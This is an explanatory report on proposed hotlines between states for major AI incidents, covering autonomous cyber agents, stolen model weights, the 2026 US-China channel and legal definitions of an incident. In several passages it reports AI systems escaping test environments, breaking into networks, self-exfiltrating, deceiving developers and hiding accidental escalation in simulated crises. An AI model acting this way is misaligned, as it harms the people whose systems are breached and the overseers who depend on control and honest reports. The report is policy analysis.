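# How states would warn each other about major AI incidents: autonomous cyber activity and leaked models

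## Why an AI incident can become a crisis between states

Governments have standing arrangements for warning each other about nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks and dangerous encounters between their armed forces. Since about 2020, researchers have proposed something similar for artificial intelligence (AI), and governments have begun to take up the idea. The proposals cover major AI incidents, which are events involving an AI system that are serious enough for one state to alert another, under a test the states have agreed on. Two kinds matter most here. Autonomous cyber activity occurs when an AI system breaks into or disrupts computer systems through specific actions that no human chose. Model leakage is the loss of exclusive control over a powerful AI model, whether a thief takes it, its developer releases it by mistake or the model copies itself out.

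### Agents, weights and developers

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Someone gives it a goal, such as finding a flaw in a program, and the agent runs commands, reads the results and tries again, sometimes for hours. The person who set the goal usually does not look at each step, so the agent can pursue the goal in ways that nobody asked for.

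Model weights are the numbers, stored as files, that make up a trained model. Whoever holds the files and has enough computing power can run the model without the company that trained it. Some companies publish their weights, while others keep them on servers they control and sell access to the model over the internet.

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States or DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Governments have not agreed on where the frontier begins. In July 2026 the consultant Paul Triolo expected American and Chinese officials to spend some of their time defining it, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Most of these developers are private companies, so they will often know about an incident before any government does.

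### An accident that looks like an attack

The danger builds in four steps.

1. An AI system acts across a border. An agent under test gets out of its test environment, say, and into the network of a foreign power company.
2. The victim state sees only the effects: outages, missing files, strange traffic.
3. It cannot tell an accident from an order, because the same effects would follow from either.
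4. It must decide before it knows. Attribution, the finding of who carried out or ordered an act, takes time, and officials meanwhile fear a second blow.

The early steps have already happened. FAI's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face reported a break-in to the FBI without knowing "who, or what" was behind it. The intruders turned out to be OpenAI's agents. No such case has yet set two states against each other, so evidence on the last step has to come from exercises.

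The most useful games are a set of four that the research organisation RAND ran in 2025, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). About fifty players took the parts of senior national security officials advising the American president. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries were reporting similar attacks, and nobody could say who was responsible. The players' advice depended on the culprit. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was an AI agent out of anyone's control, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. The first and last responses conflict, because the United States could not mobilise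 against China while working closely with it.

Some measures made sense whoever was to blame, such as hardening the defences of critical infrastructure and cutting off data centres that might be compromised. But uncertainty about further attacks pushed players towards more aggressive choices. In the second half of the exercise, they learned that runaway agents were the cause. All four groups then said that a back channel to Beijing set up beforehand would help.

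The exercise is weak evidence of what a real president would do, because roughly two thirds of the players were analysts rather than current or former officials, and the designers had written the runaway agents into the scenario. It is better evidence of what advisers would want to find out first.

Even without AI, a government seldom knows for certain whether a foreign commander acted on orders, as Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre point out in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Autonomous systems add to the doubt, because a machine can follow its programming exactly and still do something no commander wanted. An AI agent that a government has sent on a real cyber operation could also go beyond its targets, and Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* (2026) describes how that might end in military confrontation.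 The sending state would then have to explain that it ordered the intrusion but not the damage, which is much harder than explaining that the whole incident was an accident.

Rivals also tend to read each other's accidents as aggression. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes this bias as well documented in international crises and reports that language models show it too. Models played the opposing sides in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and 18 of the games included at least one accidental escalation. The simulation privately notified the model responsible and prompted it to consider telling its opponent. No model ever told its opponent that the act was unintended. Language models in a game are weak evidence of how governments would behave, but one proposed explanation, that staying ambiguous seemed to serve the player's interests, could also apply to a government.

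Having little time to decide makes a crisis more likely. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), great powers managed earlier crises partly because they had hours rather than seconds to decide and had spent decades building channels to each other. Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, raises a similar concern in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, warning that governments that distrust each other may have too little time and information to tell a technical failure from an attack, and may retaliate for an accident.

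### A stolen model in a third party's hands

A leaked model can also cause a crisis between states, though more slowly. A thief copies the weights of a powerful model and perhaps passes them on, with no visible effect at first. Later, a group with no tie to the developer's government runs the model and directs it to attack another country. The victim does not know about the theft and wrongly blames a state it usually suspects.

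Theft is worse than ordinary misuse because the developer cannot switch off a stolen copy of the model. In 2026 the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable access to two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner. A company can do that only while the model runs on servers it controls. A warning is most useful between the theft and the first attack, when other states could repair weak systems and watch for intrusions. When an attack came, they would also know to consider whoever held the stolen model as a suspect.

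In *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*, a July 2026 essay in the NonZero newsletter, the journalist Robert Wright sketches the later steps. In his scenario, a non-state group uses a hacking agent to black out part of the American power grid. Hawks in Washington blame China on circumstantial evidence, and a president retaliates by blacking out Chinese grids. China responds, and the exchange escalates to missiles. Wright's group uses a commercially available model with its safeguards defeated, but a stolen model would work as well or better. Wright does not expect this within a year or two, and argues only that even a small chance of war between nuclear powers justifies an effort to lower it.

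Two people who replied to Wright thought the chain of events would stop early. Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* doubted that anyone would wrongly blame China for such an attack, and added that retaliation for cyberattacks has tended to stay limited. An unnamed figure in AI policy said Washington would not jump to a conclusion. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) expects such agents to intensify competition between states, but it also identifies the wish to avoid undue escalation as a restraint. Wright answers that all this assumes a leader who hires honest intelligence officers and listens to them.

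In the RAND exercises, players put attribution first, as the sceptics would predict, but fear of the next attack made them more aggressive before they had an answer. Even a careful government needs facts, and in the first hours its best source may be a message from the country where the AI system came from.

### Four things people call a hotline

The word "hotline", which press reports tend to use for the whole remedy, covers four different things, and two states can have some of them without the others. Suppose an AI agent built in one country is running out of control in another country's hospital networks.

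- A dialogue is a series of regular talks. Officials of the two countries may have met every six months to discuss risks and definitions, whether or not anything had gone wrong.
- A notification is a factual message from one government to the other that an incident has happened or is under way: this agent is ours, it got out on Tuesday, nobody ordered it into your hospitals.
- An incident channel is the standing link over which that message travels, with a point of contact at each end, meaning an office or person each government has named to send and receive notifications.
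- A joint response is what the two governments then do together, such as tracing the agent's copies and shutting them down at the same time.

The difference matters when reading official texts. The White House statement on the September 2026 summit lists a dialogue and a channel as separate items, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren, 2026) proposes putting several functions under one standing body, but keeps notification procedures separate from routine information sharing and from review after an incident.

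A joint response is the most demanding form of cooperation for rivals. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses "coordination" for parties that pursue a common goal separately and "collaboration" for parties that pursue it jointly. Two states that exchange a notification and then each clean up their own networks are only coordinating. Hunting the agent together would be collaboration, and it could require a state to show its rival how its networks and tools work.

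### Where the idea came from

Dialogues, notifications and channels are what diplomats call confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that rivals take to reduce the risk of misreading each other. CNAS uses the scholar Marie-France Desjardins's list of four types: sharing information, admitting inspectors and observers, agreeing on "rules of the road" for military forces, and limiting what those forces do and how ready they are to fight. Arms control differs because states give up a weapon or some use of it. The United States and the Soviet Union turned to confidence-building measures after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, beginning with a hotline between their leaders in 1963.

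Confidence-building measures were attractive for AI partly because stronger measures looked hopeless. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, called a blanket ban on AI technologies unfeasible and unrealistic. Confidence-building measures need few parties and are easy to revise or drop, but nothing enforces them, so they work only where interests overlap. Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2021 that the United States, China and Russia had no clearly shared interests in cyberspace, where much of the present concern lies.

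The first proposals were about armed forces. *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney, 2020) suggested confidence-building measures for military AI in general. A few months later, Horowitz and Scharre outlined an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for drones and uncrewed ships, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for encounters between American and Soviet vessels. Their agreement would include rules of behaviour, notice of deployments in disputed areas and consultation between militaries, possibly with a hotline. They saw an advantage in regulating conduct because other states can watch what a drone does even if they cannot inspect its code. That advantage mostly disappears with an intrusion into a computer network, because the conduct is hidden too.

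In 2023 the discussion widened to the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) reported on a workshop held by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, which was the first to recommend hotlines for large models. Crisis hotlines and incident sharing came first on its list of measures. The participants thought a hotline could help establish who or what had caused an escalation. They could not say which model behaviours would count as an incident, why anyone would join an incident-sharing scheme, or how to get accurate reports while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy. They also left out cyber risks because they thought the subject deserved its own forum, so the workshop did not cover what is now the leading example, an AI agent breaking into foreign computers.

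*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024), published in June 2024 on the national security law website Lawfare, made the fullest early case for a hotline between Washington and Beijing. It called for either a new line or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing ones, covering civilian as well as military systems. Christian Ruhl managed a fund at the charity Founders Pledge that had already given CNAS $100,000 to study the incidents agreement, according to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. The article discloses the connection.

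Ruhl offered two scenarios. In one, an American autonomous system malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to notify its Chinese counterpart that the system's behavior is unintended. In the other, China learns that a civilian laboratory in a third country has trained a highly advanced AI, which is now gathering resources on stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. China calls Washington to ask for a joint response, and the two may have minutes to act. The third country, which could most easily shut the system down, is not on the call.

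Ruhl's reasons for a hotline were mostly practical. Prevention will sometimes fail, so states need a way to contain the incidents that result. Ordinary diplomacy is slow. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet embassy in Washington depended on a messenger to carry its telegrams to Western Union. A hotline also avoids the most contentious subjects, such as American export controls on advanced chips. Experts in both countries, including the Chinese senior colonel Zhou Bo, had spoken well of similar measures. Ruhl wanted a written agreement to accompany the hotline, modelled on a 1971 US-Soviet accord on nuclear accidents that also covered warnings of planned missile launches. An AI version might require notice of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems.

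Ruhl conceded that both sides would have to use the hotline, and that China had ignored such tools during the dispute over its spy balloon in 2023. He saw this as a reason to build the habit of using hotlines, though it could equally be a reason to expect little from them. His article appeared shortly after the American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in May 2024. Xiao notes that the two governments then went more than two years without another official conversation on the subject. They took up the idea of an incident channel in September 2026.

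## What the United States and China agreed in 2026

In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. Each government announced this in a few sentences. They left most decisions about how the channel would work for later talks, including what counts as an "incident" and which office would answer.

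### From Beijing to Washington

The talks go back to Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Guo said little about the agenda beyond developing the technology and governing it better.

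Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke more specifically of a "protocol" to keep hackers and criminal groups away from advanced models. His remark appears in *Beijing calls for deeper US–China cooperation on AI governance*, published by DawatMedia24, a small news site, so its exact wording is uncertain. But the South China Morning Post (2026) also described growing concern in both countries about misuse. Under such a protocol, each government would try to stop dangerous models from reaching these groups, but would not necessarily have to tell the other when a model leaked.

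The United States and China gave their AI talks to trade negotiators. The official AI talks of 2024 had gone through diplomatic and scientific channels, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, which cited Reuters on the change. According to the analysis, the change was practical because the trade teams already met fairly often and their contacts had proved stable. The analysis also predicted that the AI talks would lean towards trade questions such as export controls. So far, that has not happened publicly, as the AI items the two governments announced in September do not mention export controls.

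On Sunday 20 September, a few days before Xi arrived in Washington, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system* (2026). He argued that the world's two leading AI powers should be more open with each other, as with any activity that crosses borders. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentioned issues "relating to AI" but gave no specifics.

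The next day Bessent went further, telling the broadcaster CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue with an "incident line". *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reported him as saying that they still had to discuss protocols so that they could agree on the leading dangers. He suggested uncontrollable agents and non-state actors.

In the same interview, he blamed OpenAI's management rather than "a bunch of agents" for the Hugging Face break-in. His view concerns who should pay for the damage, and a foreign government could not use it to determine whether anyone had ordered a break-in.

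Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry said on the 24th that the two countries had already held their first AI dialogue as part of the trade consultations. This is why both governments' summit texts refer to a "next" round in the autumn. Some later reports, including Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, described the November round as the first.

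### The two texts compared

The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. Tulsa Today, a local news site, reprinted the wording in *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). On 26 September, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV News released a list of eight points, *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), and AI is the seventh. The table shows the AI items side by side, with the Chinese in translation.

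| | White House, via Tulsa Today | CCTV News |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "super intelligence" (SI) | "artificial intelligence" |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agreed to establish" it |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November this year" |
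| The channel | Agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agreed to establish a "communication channel for AI incidents" |

The most visible difference between the two texts is their name for AI. On 22 September, Trump announced that his administration would call AI "super intelligence", or SI, in official communications. According to the fact sheet, the two leaders agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text uses the ordinary word for AI throughout. Asked about this on 26 September, China's foreign ministry said it "respects" the American wording, but continued to use "artificial intelligence" itself. It neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim that Xi seemed to like the new name, according to *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*, an AFP report in The Straits Times.

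The two names probably cover the same thing, because Trump was renaming the whole field. But researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could argue that it was not an "SI incident" because an ordinary AI agent had caused it. The fact sheet would not settle the argument, since the closest it comes to a definition is "applicable emerging technologies".

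The other differences are smaller. The American account treats the dialogue as already existing, while the Chinese text records an agreement to create it. "By November" could mean before the month begins, but the Chinese text puts the next round within the month. Xinhua's English report, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), refers to "AI-related incidents", which is slightly broader than "AI incidents". For example, fraud using emails written by a chatbot is arguably an AI-related incident, but few people would want the hotline used for it.

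The two governments' commitments on the channel are nearly identical. Both texts record an agreement to establish one but give no date, so neither is evidence that a channel already existed.

Both texts are also weaker than what Bessent had described on 20 September. He had proposed a mechanism for notification, limited to incidents that could affect national security, but neither text includes the word "notification" or that limit. The two governments agreed to have a line but did not publicly promise to use it. Some press coverage made the agreement sound larger than it was. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the Associated Press described a channel for "handling" AI incidents, which suggests that the two governments would manage an incident together, while both texts mention only communication.

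Suppose an AI agent under test at an American company gets into the network of a hospital in Shanghai, and the company tells the US government that evening. An American official consulting the September texts would find no definition of an incident, no threshold of harm that makes a call due, no office in Beijing to contact, and no deadline for the message. The texts also do not require anyone in Beijing to answer. Berkowitz (2026) wrote on the day of the announcement, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

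Later descriptions include a rough threshold. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, says the two delegations agreed in September on a dedicated channel for "major" AI emergencies. In November, Bessent spoke of "serious" incidents. Both sides may have had a limit in mind, but these words are too vague to help an official much in deciding whether to contact the other side. The September texts are public summaries, and the delegations may have agreed on more in private.

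### The military memorandum

After the eight points in the Chinese list, CCTV News adds that the two countries' armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding soon on crisis communication and prevention. This memorandum is separate from the AI channel. A military working group on crisis communication met on 2 and 3 November, when the memorandum was still a draft.

CCTV's description of the memorandum does not mention AI. Officers are negotiating the memorandum, while the Treasury and a Chinese vice premier have led the AI talks. If a company's agent breaks into a foreign bank, the AI channel is the obvious place to report it. But a malfunctioning military system, as in Ruhl's South China Sea scenario, could be reported through either channel. Neither of the September texts gives a rule for choosing between them, and in an emergency each office might assume that the other was sending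 the warning.

### From the summit to December

The public record has little about the channel for several weeks after the summit. On 28 September, Guo said that China was ready to continue exchanges through the dialogue and wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, as Yeni Şafak reported. On 6 November, He Lifeng held a video call with Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. The Chinese summary, Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), covers trade and China's "serious concern" about recent American restrictions but does not mention AI. Such summaries are short and omit a lot, so this is only weak evidence that AI had become a lower priority.

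Bessent gave a fuller account of American aims on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He described a direct channel through which the two countries would alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This revived the idea of notification, which the September texts had dropped. He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in control of the technology. He said one purpose of the dialogue was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

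Bessent had said that the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent announced an AI agreement the next day, but it concerned military decisions rather than the dialogue. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in such decisions, and that AI should not authorise major military operations on its own. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would check it.

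As in September, the Chinese account of a shared commitment was less definite than the American one. According to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz, the Chinese foreign ministry wrote that the two countries should prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, so Bessent was describing a wider version of an existing promise. A rule about who may order an attack has little bearing on the incident channel, because it does not determine who reports an accident.

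The details of the channel were more likely to come from the dialogue itself. In September, Bessent expected the next round to be in Shenzhen in about two months. UDN later reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were still working out the agenda and participants, again through the trade consultations. As of 5 December, no official summary or news report of the round has appeared. The officials may have met without announcing it or postponed the meeting. Nothing public shows that they agreed on what counts as an incident or who would answer a call.

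On 25 November, two days before the planned round, Washington announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20% on China. China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that it reserved the right to take "necessary measures", according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). But the same week, China extended by two months its suspension of a ban on exporting several critical minerals to the United States. The extension roughly matches the trade truce between the two countries, which expires on 10 January 2027.

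The trade teams talk often, which helps keep AI on the agenda. But leaving AI to them is risky, because if the truce collapses and the trade talks stop, the officials who are supposed to be designing the AI channel will stop talking too. Even a finished channel would have this problem if the same officials ran it, and the September texts do not assign it to anyone else.

The two governments quarrelled over trade again in early December. Washington warned companies about the risks of new Chinese regulations, and China's Commerce Ministry accused it of double standards, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which is the next obvious occasion for an announcement about the channel.

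### How much to expect

Analysts disagree about how ambitious the talks should be. Paul Triolo, the consultant who expected officials to spend time defining the frontier, has in mind a crisis mechanism with red lines, meaning conduct that both governments agree to treat as unacceptable. A similar idea has support in Beijing. Li Yan (李豔) directs the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank. In *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, an essay published after the Washington summit, Li suggested that the two countries set up a system to warn each other of risks and report incidents, and draw red lines around high-risk behaviour. The essay lists models that break out of their test environments and get into other systems on their own as a shared danger, which is close to Bessent's "uncontrollable agents".

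The analyst Chris McGuire also wanted the talks to produce constraints, but later thought that relations between the two governments might not allow much more than they had already agreed. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has published an argument for a more modest goal from the start.

The argument for red lines is that without them, a channel only lets the two governments inform each other. Suppose Beijing learns through the channel that an intrusion happened because an American company lost control of an agent for the third time that year. Beijing would know the intrusion was an accident, but it would have no agreed standard to hold the company or the US government to. If the two countries had agreed on a red line against, say, testing hacking agents on machines connected to the internet, Beijing could demand that the tests stop.

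Red lines would be difficult to agree on because they restrict what companies and governments may do, and Trump has shown little interest in such restrictions. He has resisted calls to slow AI development on the grounds that slowing down would help China catch up. When he agreed to the alert system in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails, according to The Straits Times. China would bring its own demands to a larger negotiation. In the essay, Li objects to states that use core technologies as bargaining chips or cut AI supply chains in the name of national security, a common Chinese complaint about American export controls. The US Commerce Department has meanwhile further limited Chinese access to advanced chips through data centres abroad, according to TechRadar. Talks about red lines could therefore easily turn into talks about access to chips.

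To set up a plain notification channel, the two governments only have to name an office each, agree on which incidents count and set a time limit for the first message. Neither has to slow its companies down or let the other inspect a model. Xiao made a related argument before the summit, in the essay that Tsinghua University also published in Chinese as 肖 (2026), *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*. Xiao argued that dialogue cannot end the competition between the two countries, but it can help them manage shared risks and keep the competition from causing a crisis.

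Some observers of the summit thought even modest steps mattered. According to ABC News, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an attempt to make relations less dependent on the two presidents. ABC News also reported that George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thought other countries might copy the notification mechanism.

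So far, the results support those who expected little. More than two months after the summit, the two presidents have met again and Bessent has given a speech on the subject, but neither government has publicly said which incidents the channel covers. Two months is not long for a negotiation between rivals, and the details could still come in Miami or at a later round. But the ambition of the red lines does not explain the lack of a definition, because even the most limited channel would need to define which incidents it covers.

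## What counts as a major AI incident

The two governments could start their definition from the tests that international bodies, legislatures and researchers have drawn up since 2024 for deciding which AI incidents are serious. Most of these tests are meant to help companies know when to report to a regulator. They differ more than their similar wording suggests, and an accident that is serious under one test can fall outside another altogether.

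### Incidents, hazards and near misses

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sets out five terms that sort events by whether harm has happened and how bad it is or could be. The OECD's members are mostly wealthy democracies, and China is not one of them.

- An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. The harm can be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment.
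- A serious AI incident does a graver version of the same harm. Someone dies, for example, or the disruption of critical infrastructure is both serious and irreversible.
- An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources.
- An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident.
- A serious AI hazard could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

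The OECD classes near misses as hazards, not incidents. If an AI agent got into a dam's control system and an engineer cut it off before it opened the gates, the OECD would call this a serious hazard, as long as the intrusion itself broke nothing. Others would call it an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes any "alleged harm or near-harm event", according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which reports on a closed meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025. The September 2026 texts don't define "incident", so an official could read them as including or excluding the dam case.

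"Emergency" and "crisis" describe the response more than the harm. In ordinary usage, an emergency needs urgent action, and it becomes a crisis when the people in charge can no longer manage it with the means they have prepared. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper from The Future Society, a think tank, that distinguishes between AI incidents, emergencies and crises and urges governments to prepare for crises. The OECD's "disaster" is close to a crisis in this sense. But a crisis between states can start with much less harm. Although the agent in the dam did no damage, the government that finds it may still conclude that a rival was preparing an attack.

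The experts in London disagreed about other parts of the definition besides near misses. Some definitions include only accidents and malfunctions, while others also include deliberate misuse of a system that works as designed, such as fraud with faked video. Definitions also differ on whether to include slow effects on society, such as people losing their jobs to automation, or only discrete events. An incident channel could probably leave out job losses without much argument. Misuse is harder to leave out, because it includes cases such as a criminal using a stolen model to attack another country's hospitals.

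### Triggers based on harm

The simplest trigger is an amount of damage. The clearest example is California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, which requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office. The law's highest thresholds are more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

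Those numbers apply to only one of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident. A developer must also report if it loses control of a frontier model, or if someone gains unauthorized access to the model's weights, and this causes death or bodily injury. Finally, it must report if a model deceives it to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, and the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. So one injury can be enough when a developer loses control of its model, but property damage alone must exceed a billion dollars.

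According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators narrowed certain categories in an earlier version of the bill to events that actually result in harm. This was one of many changes made to address opponents' concerns. It lightened companies' reporting duty but also removed some cases in which a report could have served as a warning.

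The European Union's AI Act has almost no numbers. Its definition of a "serious incident" closely follows the same list as the OECD's: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains what several of these words mean in practice:

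- Serious harm to health can include a condition that puts a person in hospital or prolongs a stay there.
- A disruption can be serious if it might cause an imminent threat to life, and also if it disrupts social and economic activities.
- A disruption can be irreversible if it destroys specialised equipment that is hard to replace, or if patient records are lost and nobody can reliably reconstruct them.

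The threshold is therefore fairly low for harm to a person and much higher for harm to infrastructure. A day-long power cut across a city might not qualify if the grid comes back undamaged and nobody gets hurt. If a company cannot yet tell whether a disruption is irreversible, the Commission says it should send an initial report anyway.

The guidance applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure or employment. An amendment has postponed the rules for these systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, which the guidance does not cover. That duty matters more here because most hacking agents run on such models. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act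 Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

TC260, a Chinese national standards committee, issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services in September 2025. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and cover AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. Zhang and colleagues focus mainly on catastrophes, which they expect to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They chose this level to match both the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters and the numbers in SB 53. Anyone drafting a shared scale for China and the United States could take some encouragement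 from this match, but it covers only the most severe incidents, and SB 53 is the law of only one American state.

### Triggers based on the type of event

A second approach is to list events that always require an alert, however little harm they have done so far. The World Health Organization's rules have included such a list for years. Under them, a government must report any case of smallpox, even if the only patient recovers. By the time enough people are sick to meet a threshold of harm, the disease may have spread to several countries.

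For AI, the list could include events such as the theft of a powerful model's weights or a developer losing control of an agent. An official can apply such a list quickly, because they only have to decide whether a listed event happened. But the two governments would have to agree on what the entries mean, and "loss of control" is much vaguer than "smallpox". There is no equivalent of a virus test to determine whether an agent that ignored an instruction for ten minutes was out of control or just badly configured.

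Existing laws make little use of such lists. SB 53's clause on models that deceive their developers is one of the few triggers that require no injury or damage. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, as Zhang and colleagues note. That category is at least defined by the kind of event rather than the number of deaths.

### Patterns of small events

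A single fault can cause many incidents that each fall below a threshold of serious harm. Suppose a fault makes a popular AI agent delete files when it connects to a certain kind of database, and forty clinics in twelve countries each lose an afternoon of work. Together, these cases show that the same fault could soon shut down a large hospital.

The OECD's definitions can cover such cases because they include a "series of events", and Perset and Aranda add that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one. The EU's draft guidance is weaker on this point. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the guidance assumes one system causes one event. Its example is the 2010 "Flash Crash", when automated trading systems reacted to each other and wiped nearly a trillion dollars off market prices within minutes.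 No single program was to blame, so such an event might go unreported under a rule that depends on identifying a faulty system.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at financial firms, already requires a firm to add up incidents that share a root cause and judge them together. A bank can do this because it sees all its own failures. With the forty clinics, each government would see only a few cases. The agent's developer might see all of them, or none if the agent runs on customers' computers.

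### A definition written for Washington and Beijing

Unlike the tests so far, the one in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* was designed for governments that might blame each other. Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published the proposal after the Beijing summit of May 2026. They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers human life or property in a way that requires "an urgent large-scale response". They exclude slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse at its job.

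This definition suits a channel between states better than the laws do, for two reasons. An event only has to endanger people or property, so an official can send a warning before any harm happens. The event must also require a large, urgent response, which fits the warning's purpose of letting the other government act in time.

Karson and Koh would also keep "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" off the channel. This makes sense politically, since neither side will use a safety channel to confess to espionage. But the rule is easier for the sender to apply than for the victim, because the sender usually knows whether it ordered an intrusion. In the first hours, the victim does not know whether a state is responsible, so if it suspected an attack, it would have to treat that uncertainty as a good enough reason to call and ask what is happening.

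The meaning of "large-scale" is also debatable. A few technicians might be enough to respond to an intrusion into one hospital, unless the agent is about to move to another.

### An eight-step test

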